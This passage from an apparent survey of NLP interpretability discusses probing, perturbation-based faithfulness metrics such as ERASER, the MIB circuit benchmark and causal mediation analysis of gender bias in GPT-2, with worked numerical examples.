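Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use clues from meaning, and they explicitly make no claim about what the models have learned. The probes were not trained on nonsense, and there were too few invented words to train new probes. Most of these words were presumably missing from the models' training data too, so some of the drop in performance may be due to unfamiliar input.

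They also object that trees without labels or directions are a very reduced form of syntax. For a sentence of n words there are n^(n−2) such trees, which is only 125 for five words. If the tree has a root and directions, and each connection has one of k labels, the number becomes

n · n^(n−2) · k^(n−1)

With UD's 36 labels, a five-word sentence has just over a billion possible trees. Learning which trees are common can help a probe much more when it chooses among 125 trees than when it chooses among a billion.

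The nonsense test also assumes that grammar is separate from meaning, an idea Hall Maudslay and Cotterell take from generative linguistics. There is no obvious reason why a network that learns to predict words would keep the two apart. Some phenomena also involve both. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) studies one, the Chinese reflexive "ziji" (roughly "self"), which can refer to someone outside its own clause. Sentences made of invented words are a poor test of such cases.

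### Trees from the impact matrix

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, extracted trees from BERT without training a probe. They measured how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of every other word. To find the impact of "Obama" on "receives", they would mask "receives", run BERT and record the vector at that position. They would then mask "Obama" as well, run BERT again and record the vector at the same position. The impact is the distance between the two vectors:

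f(x_i, x_j) = ‖ H(x \ {x_i})_i − H(x \ {x_i, x_j})_i ‖

Here x \ {x_i} is the sentence with word i masked, and H(…)_i is BERT's vector at position i. The values for all pairs of words form the impact matrix. A standard parsing algorithm then searches for the tree whose connections have the greatest total impact.

The table compares these trees with UD annotations of 1,000 English sentences. The last column gives a score designed to depend less on which of two connected words the annotators chose as the head. All figures are percentages.

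| Method | Correct heads | Correct connections, any direction | Score neutral about heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact matrix | 41.7 | 52.1 | 69.6 |
| Next word as head | 35.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 |

The impact matrix has a small advantage when the direction must match UD and a much larger one on the neutral score. The method found only 10.2% of the heads when BERT had random weights, so most of the structure comes from training. All of these methods were given the correct root.

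Some of the errors are differences between schemes. In "It closed on Sunday", the impact matrix makes "on" the head of "Sunday", as SUD would, while UD makes "Sunday" the head of "on". This is a single example, but it suggests that the preference for UD in the 13-language study may not be a fixed property of BERT.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the trees are useful by giving them to a network that classifies opinions about particular aspects of a product, such as the salads in a restaurant review. On restaurant reviews, the network's accuracy was 81.21% with BERT's trees and 80.98% with trees from a conventional parser. On laptop reviews, it was 75.99% with BERT's trees and 76.08% with the parser's. Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT's trees are useful even where they differ from the linguists' trees. But on restaurant reviews, the same network reached 81.12% using only each word's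 distance from the aspect in the sentence, so trees of either kind made hardly any difference there.

The method needs no labels, but it still assumes that syntax is tree-structured. The parsing algorithm returns a tree for any matrix, including one computed from a BERT model with random weights.

### Classes learned from yes-or-no labels

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave a probe as little information about the categories as they could. Its training labels said only whether a phrase was a named entity, for example, and not whether it was a person, a date or an organisation. The probe had 32 unnamed classes to sort the phrases into:

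P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ_i exp(W_i · x)), for i from 1 to 32

In this formula, x is the representation, W_i · x is its score for class i, and σ(log S) equals S / (1 + S). With three classes and scores of 2, −1 and −1, S would be about 8.1, and the probability of "yes" would be 8.1 / 9.1, or about 0.89. The phrase would go into the first class, which has the highest score. Two extra terms in the loss encourage the probe to use many classes overall and to assign each phrase clearly to one of them.

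If a class matches a familiar category, the match is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe's score, because the probe found the class without being given the category. One of ELMo's classes matched the annotated category of persons well, with an F1 score of 0.81. BERT scored only 0.48 on persons but did better than ELMo on dates (0.70 against 0.38). Neither model had a class for laws, events or languages. For numbers, the annotators distinguished "three" from "third", whereas both models separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones.

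The probe split the main PropBank semantic roles into finer ones and produced many more classes than the annotation has. The annotated roles are equivalent to about 9 equally common classes, BERT's to 19 and ELMo's to 22. PropBank's numbered roles mean different things for different verbs, which is also why the results for PropBank and FrameNet differed in the study of role schemes.

Michael and colleagues warn that their method can miss structure present in a model, and that the classes may depend on the probe and on how the model splits words. Human categories also influenced the result. Researchers still had to define what counts as a named entity, and in preliminary experiments, Michael and colleagues chose the strength of the two extra terms by how well the classes matched the annotations. Without these terms, the probe effectively formed about 3 classes of entities in BERT instead of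 7, so the number of classes partly reflects that choice.

### Clusters that people have to name

Dalvi and colleagues ran BERT-base on news sentences and, without using any labels, grouped each layer's vectors for about 210,000 word occurrences into 1,000 clusters. At each step, the clustering algorithm merges the two groups that add the least variation within clusters when combined.

Three annotators then examined 279 clusters from the last layer, together with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Some of these categories, such as separate groups for land, sea and flying animals, do not appear in any standard tag set. One cluster combined "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", a stereotype that a search for parts of speech would not have revealed.

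Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, and this rose to 50% when the researchers merged the tags into nine broad ones. Patterns of capital letters matched 23%, and every other set of categories matched fewer than 10%.

These figures are compatible with the high accuracy of part-of-speech probes. A probe can learn which directions in the vector space matter for the tags and ignore the rest, whereas clustering uses all 768 dimensions and depends most on whatever affects the distances most. Parts of speech can therefore be easy to decode without being the main way BERT groups words.

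The annotators needed 174 labels, of which 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. This count probably understates the role of syntax, because Dalvi and colleagues had removed function words such as prepositions, as well as all words that occurred more than ten times, to keep the clustering manageable. UD and SUD differ most in how they treat function words, and a syntactic grouping would be easiest to see among these words.

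Clustering also only postpones the need for human categories. The annotators agreed substantially but not completely on which clusters were meaningful (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People who look for a pattern will often find one, as with the lists of words that activate a neuron. The remaining 36 clusters are just as hard to interpret. They may be accidents of the algorithm, or, as Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge, BERT may have learned a relation that people cannot recognise.

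Automatic naming saves work but brings back the predefined categories. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) labels clusters automatically with existing tags. Where no single tag covered 90% of a cluster's words, the researchers had to inspect the cluster themselves, and found mixtures such as "Swedish" and "Sweden", an adjective and a proper noun that refer to the same country. The features of sparse autoencoders raise the same problem, since people also have to name them from examples. Researchers can test a proposed name by using it to predict which new words will belong to the cluster. If the predictions are right, the name describes the cluster beyond the examples that suggested it.

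## How an analysis is shown to be correct

Predicting which new words belong to a cluster tests the cluster's name, because the prediction can fail. Most published explanations were never tested this way. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed, 32 had no evaluation or only an informal one, typically a discussion of how well a few examples fitted human intuition. Explanations were compared with ground truth in 12 papers and judged by people in nine. Only 18 papers had such evaluations, so at least three used both methods. The number of human judges ranged from 1 to 25.

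Belinkov and Glass complained that few authors evaluated their visualizations beyond showing examples. Rogers and colleagues also warned that visualizations often rest on hand-picked examples and are not definitive evidence.

The surveys did not agree on what makes an analysis good. Belinkov and Glass wanted quantitative results, while Belinkov, in a later review, called for baselines and controls. Danilevsky and colleagues separated fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's workings, from how easily people understand it. They found that many papers did not specify which of the two they evaluated.

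### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the prediction. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Suppose a model uses a defendant's postcode to predict that he will reoffend, but the explanation lists his earlier convictions. A judge would probably find the explanation convincing and would not learn about the postcode.

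An explanation can help its users without being faithful, so improved user performance is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the classifier more when the highlighting looks sensible, so they will make better decisions. They will still learn nothing about how the classifier works.

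For the same reason, they argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also argue that the evaluation should not depend on the correct answers to the task, because researchers need to explain a model's mistakes too.

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests but left open whether they are true. The last column of the table gives a reason to doubt each one.

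| Assumption | Resulting test | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way | Their explanations should match | Two networks can reach the same answers by different calculations |
| A model reasons similarly when it decides similarly on similar inputs | Explanations of similar inputs should match | There is no obvious measure of similarity between texts |
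| Each part of the input contributes independently | Removing an important word should change the prediction | The effect of "good" depends on whether "not" precedes it |

Researchers mostly used such tests to show that a method was not faithful, as in the dispute over attention. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because a researcher who searches long enough can find a counterexample to any method. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and the two will differ for some inputs.

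They therefore want to measure faithfulness by degree, though they do not propose a measure. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable only for a group of similar inputs. Knowing this is more useful than concluding that every method fails. How much faithfulness is enough also depends on the purpose, since a judge needs a more reliable explanation than a developer looking for a bug.

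### Agreement with human rationales

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence, called a rationale, for the correct answer. The tasks include classifying film reviews, checking claims against source texts and answering common-sense questions.

One measure takes the number of words that appear in both the model's rationale and the person's, and divides it by the number that appear in either. If a person marks six words and the model selects five, and four words are in both sets, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.

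Comparing an explanation with a human rationale measures plausibility. If a classifier has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation will identify the shortcut and so differ from the human rationale. People also disagree with each other. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement between annotators for six datasets, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

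To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete words and observe the prediction:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

m(x)_j is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label j for the text x, and r is the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when the rationale is deleted, so it should be high. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale remains, so it should be low.

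The review "dull but charming", which illustrated LIME, can serve again. The classifier gives it a 73% probability of being positive.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| but | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| dull | 0.88 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Both measures rank "charming" as the best rationale and "dull" as the worst, although "dull" clearly affects the classifier's output. A rationale scores better for including words that support the prediction and worse for including words that count against it, so a complete account of the classifier's reasoning could score worse than a one-sided one. The measures can also miss redundant evidence, as can removing single attention weights.

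Many methods give every word a score instead of selecting a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results:

(1/(|B| + 1)) Σ_k [m(x)_j − m(x \ r_k)_j], for k from 0 to |B|

In this formula, |B| is the number of steps, here five, and r_k contains the words deleted by step k. Nothing is deleted at step 0. If the probability falls by 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.55 at the five steps, the comprehensiveness is 1.20/6, or 0.20.

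The table compares three methods and a random order on two of the datasets, using classifiers built on BERT. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks the words in the human rationale above all other words.

| Method | Film reviews: agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Common-sense questions: agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
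| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

Attention agreed best with people on both datasets, but LIME did better on both measures of faithfulness. On the common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people less than a random order did. One method can therefore be more plausible than another but less faithful.

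LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all five datasets with BERT-based classifiers. Part of this advantage probably comes from the test, because both measures delete words from the input, which is also how LIME calculates its scores.

Researchers have also evaluated the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) checks how often a measure scores a relatively faithful explanation higher than a random one, and how many model runs the measure requires. It recommends comprehensiveness and sufficiency on both grounds. But scoring faithful explanations above random ones is an easy standard, and a measure that meets it may still fail to distinguish between two good methods.

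### When the shortened text is unlike the training data

A classifier trained on complete reviews may never have processed a fragment such as "but charming". If deleting a word leaves such a fragment and the classifier's confidence falls, the cause may be the unusual text more than the missing word.

Deleting random words is a partial control, since it also produces strange texts. On the natural language inference dataset in ERASER, deleting words in random order gave a comprehensiveness of 0.081, compared with 0.437 for LIME's order, so strangeness alone can't explain LIME's result. Sufficiency is harder to interpret, because the drop in probability may be mainly due to how little text is left. The probability fell by 0.487 on average when only randomly chosen words remained, and by 0.583 when only the words with the most attention remained.

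Another solution is to retrain the model on the shortened texts. Hooker and colleagues (2019) did this for images with a method called ROAR. The retrained model is accustomed to incomplete inputs, but it is a different model. If its accuracy stays high, the original model may still have relied on the deleted words, because the retrained one may have learned to use others.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites two further proposals by Madsen and colleagues. In the first, they mask the most important words, retrain the model, and recalculate the importance of the remaining words before masking more. This also identifies words that become important only after others are masked. In the second, they fine-tune the model on texts with randomly masked words from the start, so that the masked texts used in the test resemble its training data. This avoids retraining for every test,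 but it can't be applied to a model already in use without changing that model.

Researchers can also leave the text complete and replace some of the model's internal states with states from a run on another input, a method called activation patching. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses it to measure how faithful written explanations are, partly because unusual inputs could invalidate the findings. The model itself computes each copied state, but it may never produce the combination of states from two inputs in a normal run.

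### Untrained models and planted answers

Some tests check whether a method gives a positive result even when there is nothing to find. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) used several analysis methods to look for information about speech sounds in trained speech-processing networks, and repeated each analysis on the same networks with random weights. They concluded that researchers must report results for randomly initialized models. The comparison can expose a misleading result, but it can't show that a result on the trained network is correct.

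To check whether an analysis is correct, researchers need a case in which they know the answer. Poerner and colleagues (2018) created such cases by joining sentences from documents on different topics. If a classifier assigns the combined text to one topic, a good explanation should highlight a sentence from a document on that topic. This test requires no human rationales, but it assumes that the classifier did use such a sentence.

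Researchers have more control when they plant a shortcut in the training data. For example, they could add one meaningless word to every positive review and another to every negative one, then train a classifier. If swapping the two words reverses the classifier's predictions, it is relying on them, and a faithful explanation must rank them as the most important words. Kumar and colleagues used a related idea when they tested concept removal on classifiers that had not learned to use the concept.

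A simpler option is to test a method on a model that people can read directly. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics* suggests linear regression, whose weights provide a correct explanation. Danilevsky and colleagues similarly recommend rules and decision trees. However, a method may work on a linear model or a single planted word and still fail on a network in which thousands of components interact.

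### A survey organised around faithfulness

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, made faithfulness the principle for comparing methods. They review over 110 methods in five categories:

- similarity-based methods, which explain a prediction by similar examples;
- analysis of a model's internal structures, including attention weights and probes;
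- backpropagation-based methods, such as gradient saliency;
- counterfactual intervention, which changes the input or the internal representations and observes the output;
- self-explanatory models, which produce an explanation as part of their design.

The categories reflect how a method obtains its evidence, which helps a reader judge how the method could go wrong. For instance, a method that explains a prediction by finding similar training examples may return examples that had no influence on that prediction.

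Lyu and colleagues also compare ways of evaluating faithfulness, including perturbation tests such as those in ERASER and tests on models whose workings are known. The survey puts amnesic probing in the same category as deleting words from a text. Both are interventions, so the same questions about side effects and unnatural inputs apply to both.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal components. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests two kinds of method. One is for finding a circuit, a set of components and connections that performs a task. The other is for finding the part of a representation that holds a particular variable.

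One of the tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". To test a circuit, the benchmark keeps the circuit's states and replaces everything outside it with states from a counterfactual input that has a different answer. If the circuit contains what matters, the model should still prefer "Mary". The score is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

m is how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the answer to the counterfactual input, before the scores are turned into probabilities. N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for N, −4 for ∅ and 2 for C, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

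A large circuit can easily reach a high score, so the benchmark requires circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and combines their scores in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the connections. CPR is high if the circuits perform well, and CMD is low if they behave like the full model. If f were 0.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR would be 1, but CMD would be 0.5, because no circuit matches the model. Both measures are graded, as Jacovi and Goldberg had wanted, but they give little weight to small circuits, which are much easier for people to understand. Circuits with up to a tenth of the connections determine only a tenth of the area.

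Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. The first column of results below shows the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in this circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. The other columns show CMD on the names task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
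| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, average states | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark, but a simpler gradient estimate recovered more of the known circuit. Patching each connection separately did very well on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that this method is slow, so they used fewer examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict their combined effect. Only one model had a planted circuit, so it is hard to know which ranking to trust. The disagreement at least shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses.

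*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team improved the results by averaging the scores of several methods, and another by discarding connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. Arad and colleagues write that all submissions did at least about as well as the strongest baselines, but their table includes clear exceptions. For example, a method that scores whole paths had a CMD of 0.57 for Qwen-2.5 on the names task, where the best baseline had 0.01.

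Their results also show that a high CPR doesn't mean a circuit behaves like the full model. On the names task, integrated gradients over inputs had a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2, so its circuits favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the full model did. The same method had a CMD of 0.04. For any one set of circuits, CMD must be at least the difference between CPR and 1, which here is 2.20, so the two figures must come from different circuits. A researcher can't cite both as evidence that one circuit performs well and also matches the model.

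The benchmark tests a variable by starting from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Researchers take the part of the representation that supposedly holds the carried digit and replace it with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of replacements that produce the predicted answer.

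The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the vector space using the hypothesis as supervision. For the continent of a city in Gemma-2, it averaged 75% across layers, compared with 66% for selected neurons, 64% for selected sparse autoencoder features and 48% for the whole vector. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons, which is consistent with the results of AxBench. The methods ranked in the same order for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with averages of 77%, 66%, 58% and 46%.

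No method convincingly found the carried digit. In Gemma-2, all results were at chance, and the best layer in Llama-3.1 reached 65%. Either the methods failed or the models do not add this way, and the scores can't show which. Mueller and colleagues also consider it possible that the digit is stored in a non-linear form. One team in the competition made significant gains on this part of the benchmark with non-linear methods. But as with powerful probes, a flexible enough method may construct the variable itself, so researchers would need to test it on an untrained model or one known not to use the variable.

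## What the surveys left out and how later reviews divide the field

Most of the surveys have no category for methods that search a network for circuits. Trying to classify specific studies helps reveal such gaps. The table classifies five: the probe that Shi, Padhi and Knight trained on translation states, the agreement test by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, LIME, the neuron ranking by Dalvi and colleagues, and a 2020 study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues. The classification is this reference's own. A dash means that the survey has no category for the study, and "for BERT" marks a category that would include the same experiment if the researchers had used BERT.

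| Survey | Translation probe | Agreement test | LIME | Neuron ranking | Gender-bias study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | Linguistic information | Linguistic information, challenge sets | Explaining predictions | Linguistic information | Other methods |
| Rogers and colleagues | Syntactic knowledge, for BERT | Syntactic knowledge, for BERT | — | — | Attention heads, for BERT |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | — | — | Local, post-hoc | — | — |
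| Belinkov | Basic probing experiment | — | — | Basic probing experiment | — |
| Sajjad and colleagues | — | — | — | Probing-based | Causation-based, for single neurons |
| Madsen and colleagues | Global, linguistic information | Global, linguistic information | Local, input features | Global, linguistic information | Class explanation |

In 12 of the 30 cases, the survey has no category for the study. Only Madsen and colleagues have a named category for every study. Belinkov and Glass can also place all five, but the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues has to go among their miscellaneous methods, although their table of challenge sets includes the two collections of test sentences that the study later used to examine attention heads. LIME would fit their theme of explaining predictions, but they do not cite it, although it appeared two years before their survey.

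Some categories are missing because they fell outside a survey's stated scope, so readers know to look for them elsewhere. If a survey omits a topic without comment, readers may assume that there was no research on it.

### Limits the authors stated

In a footnote, Belinkov excludes interventions that do not use probes, such as those by Bau, Lakretz and Vig. Belinkov co-wrote two of these three studies, so the exclusion was deliberate. This is reasonable for a short article about probing classifiers, but it narrows the discussion of causation. All the interventions the article covers in detail use a classifier to find the property they change, whereas the excluded studies switched off units or replaced their activations directly. A reader who knows only this review could conclude that interventions always require a probe.

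Danilevsky and colleagues state that they exclude explanations of a model's general behaviour, which accounts for their four dashes. They are less exact about where their papers come from. Their appendix names four NLP conferences, and 42 of the 50 papers appeared at three of these. But one subgroup contains a single paper, which derives a taxonomy from a network's embeddings and appeared at KDD, a data-mining conference. One paper makes little difference to the totals, but it shows that the survey also included papers found outside the stated search.

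Rogers and colleagues limit their survey to BERT in its title. They mention GPT-3, which came out the same year, only as an example of how large models had become. It had 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as BERT-base. In a footnote, they report that GPT-2's attention to grammatically related words is also highest in the middle layers.

Keeping to BERT made the results comparable but much harder to generalise. Most leading language models now predict each word from the preceding ones alone, as GPT models do, so researchers can't assume that findings about BERT carry over to them. Sajjad and colleagues report, for example, that linguistic knowledge is spread widely across BERT's layers, whereas in XLNet, a model of a similar period that predicts words one after another, a few layers are mainly responsible for each concept.

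### Languages, training and generation

The surveys are not limited to English, but most of the research they describe is. Belinkov and Glass identified this as a gap. All 18 challenge sets in their table involve English, and of the 12 that do not test translation, 11 are only in English. The exception is the agreement test by Gulordava and colleagues. The 18 sets cover eight languages, all of them Indo-European except Hebrew.

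A similar count is impossible for studies of linguistic information because the corresponding table has no column for language. The table of adversarial attacks doesn't have one either. For example, a reader can't tell from the tables whether a finding about the hidden states of a recurrent network comes from English or from several languages.

This is partly because annotated datasets in other languages are scarce, as Belinkov pointed out. The focus on English raises a concern about fairness to other languages, and it also limits what researchers can learn about models. For example, English marks grammatical case only on pronouns, so researchers can learn little from English about how a model represents the case of nouns. Large multilingual test sets such as MultiBLiMP now allow broader comparisons, but only for the phenomena they cover.

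The surveys pay much less attention to training dynamics, meaning how a network's knowledge develops during training. Belinkov and Glass mention the topic in their historical note, but none of their six themes covers it. The primer on BERT by Rogers and colleagues has a long section on training, but most of it is about improving the finished model, for instance with larger batches or different ways of masking words.

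The surveys report some comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning. According to the primer, fine-tuning changes BERT's last layers most, and restoring the original weights of the lower layers does little harm. Sajjad and colleagues cite a study which found that, after fine-tuning, the neurons for linguistic knowledge had shifted to lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet, while BERT's higher layers still contained them. These comparisons show what changed, but not when it changed or in what order a model first acquired its knowledge.

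Belinkov comes closer to that question by citing an experiment in which models needed less training data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode commonsense knowledge. But the experiment compared models trained separately on different amounts of data, rather than following one model as it learned.

The surveys have no category for training dynamics, the study of how a model changes as it is trained. None explains the omission, which makes it look like an oversight. The topic was not new, since Saphra and Lopez had followed a language model through its training in 2019. But such work was difficult because developers usually published only a model's final weights. It became easier in 2023, when Biderman and colleagues released the Pythia models, each with 154 versions saved during training.

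The surveys discuss text generation but have no separate category for studies of how a model composes a text. Belinkov and Glass observed that attacks on text-generating systems mainly concerned translation. Of the 22 attack methods in their table, eight target systems that produce text, and five of these include translation. Sajjad and colleagues describe an experiment in which Suau and colleagues changed neurons in a GPT model to make it write about chosen topics, but the survey treats this as an application of neuron analysis.

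This is due more to the tasks of the period than to carelessness. Many systems produced a single label, so a local explanation covered the whole output. A language model that writes a 200-word answer makes at least 200 predictions. An explanation of one word is local, but the user probably wants to know why the model gave that answer. Explaining a whole answer is an intermediate case with no obvious place in the division into local and global explanations.

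### Causal mediation, step by step

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. If a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure is a mediator, and researchers can ask how much of the benefit depends on it.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this idea to gender bias in GPT-2. The cause is a change to the text, the effect is a change in the model's prediction, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. For a neuron, the procedure has four steps:

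1. Give the model a text u, such as "The nurse said that", and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word: y(u) = P(he | u) / P(she | u).
2. Replace "nurse" with "man" to get a second text u′, and measure the ratio again. The change is the total effect.
3. Go back to "nurse", but set the neuron to the value z′ that it had for "man". The change in the ratio is the indirect effect, which passes through the neuron.
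4. Use "man", but keep the neuron at the value z that it had for "nurse". The change is the direct effect, which reaches the output by other routes.

The formulas express each change as a proportion of the original ratio:

total effect = y(u′) / y(u) − 1

indirect effect = y(u, z′) / y(u) − 1

direct effect = y(u′, z) / y(u) − 1

The following table uses invented numbers.

| Word in the text | Neuron's value taken from | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
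|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.2 | Starting point |
| man | man | 4.0 | Total: 19 |
| nurse | man | 0.5 | Indirect: 1.5 |
| man | nurse | 3.6 | Direct: 17 |

The neuron alone raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.5, a noticeable effect, but most of the influence bypasses it. The direct and indirect effects add up to 18.5, slightly less than the total. The sum would equal the total if the neuron's contribution to the ratio were simply added to that of the rest of the network, but it can differ when components strengthen or weaken one another. Vig and colleagues found that the sum approximated the total effect in their experiments.

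They repeated the procedure for many texts and components. For attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, test sets in which a pronoun can refer to people in different occupations, and swapped "she" and "he". The heads with the largest indirect effects were in the middle layers of each GPT-2 model, and the top heads overlapped considerably across different versions of the data. They also ran the analysis on a GPT-2 model with random weights, a kind of control that many early probing studies lacked.

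The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) summarises the main findings, which are that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network and that components could amplify or suppress one another's effects.

The method requires two texts and a measure of the output. Unlike probing, it doesn't require researchers to train a classifier or label the model's internal states. It also differs from setting a neuron to zero, because the replacement value comes from a real run of the model.

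The meaning of the result depends on the pair of texts. "Nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender, because "man" is not an occupation and refers to a gender by definition. A large indirect effect shows that a neuron influences the choice between "he" and "she", but not that it stores a stereotype about nurses, since a neuron that responds to words such as "man" and "woman" could have the same effect.

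This explains why the study is hard to classify. It has features of a challenge set, because it compares the probabilities of two words, and of neuron analysis, because it examines single units. But its main idea is to compare causal paths, and only Sajjad and colleagues made causation one of their main categories.

### Why circuit analysis developed separately

Measuring an indirect effect, like activation patching, requires copying internal states between runs of the model. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) compares causal mediation with automated circuit discovery and a third method that learns which components to mask. It applies all three to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small to find those that introduce gender bias at the position where the model predicts the next word. The methods identified overlapping sets of components but required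 very different amounts of computation.

Despite this similarity, circuit analysis developed largely in a different community. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe tell its history in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Research on circuits began with image-recognition networks, where Chris Olah and colleagues traced how simple features combine into more complex ones. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic analysed small Transformer language models, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete certain sentences about people such as Mary and John.

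Many of these researchers came to the subject through concern about the safety of advanced AI. They often published on their own websites and discussed results in online forums, whereas the NLP community met at conferences and at BlackboxNLP. A search of conference proceedings, such as the one by Danilevsky and colleagues, would have missed much of the safety researchers' work. Timing also mattered, since Belinkov's review of probing was accepted in September 2021, three months before the study of small Transformers appeared.

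Research on language models was never completely separate from research on image models. When Sajjad and colleagues discuss matrix factorization, a way to find groups of neurons, they cite a study of image models by Olah and colleagues. The only application of the method to language models that Sajjad and colleagues knew of was in a blog post.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

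- research that makes causal claims about a model's internal workings;
- any research on a model's internals;
- the work of the community that grew up around circuits;
- all research on interpretability.

The gender-bias study is mechanistic in the first two senses but came from outside the circuits community. An ordinary probing study fits the second sense but not the first. When two reviews of "mechanistic" research cover different literature, they may be using the word differently.

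Both authors come from NLP, and Wiegreffe took part in the dispute over attention, so their history may give more weight to that community's earlier work than a history written by a member of the other community would. Their main point is still hard to deny, since causal mediation and activation patching are the same intervention under different names. The two communities have also moved closer. In 2025, BlackboxNLP hosted the competition to find circuits and causal variables.

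### Four later ways to sort the literature

Later reviewers had to make room for circuits and for much larger models. They chose four different solutions.

| Review | Basis of sorting | Kept | Renamed or moved | Dropped as a main category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues (2022) | Part of the network | Neurons, probing | Self-explaining becomes intrinsic | Linguistic knowledge, challenge sets |
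| Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) | Causal mediator | Neurons, heads, layers | Ablation becomes one way to intervene on a mediator | Local and global explanations |
| Calderon and Reichart (2024) | Needs of stakeholders | Local and global, post-hoc | Self-explaining becomes intrinsic | Linguistic knowledge |
| López-Otal and colleagues (2025) | Branch of linguistics | Syntax | Semantic knowledge becomes lexico-semantics | World knowledge, explanations of predictions |

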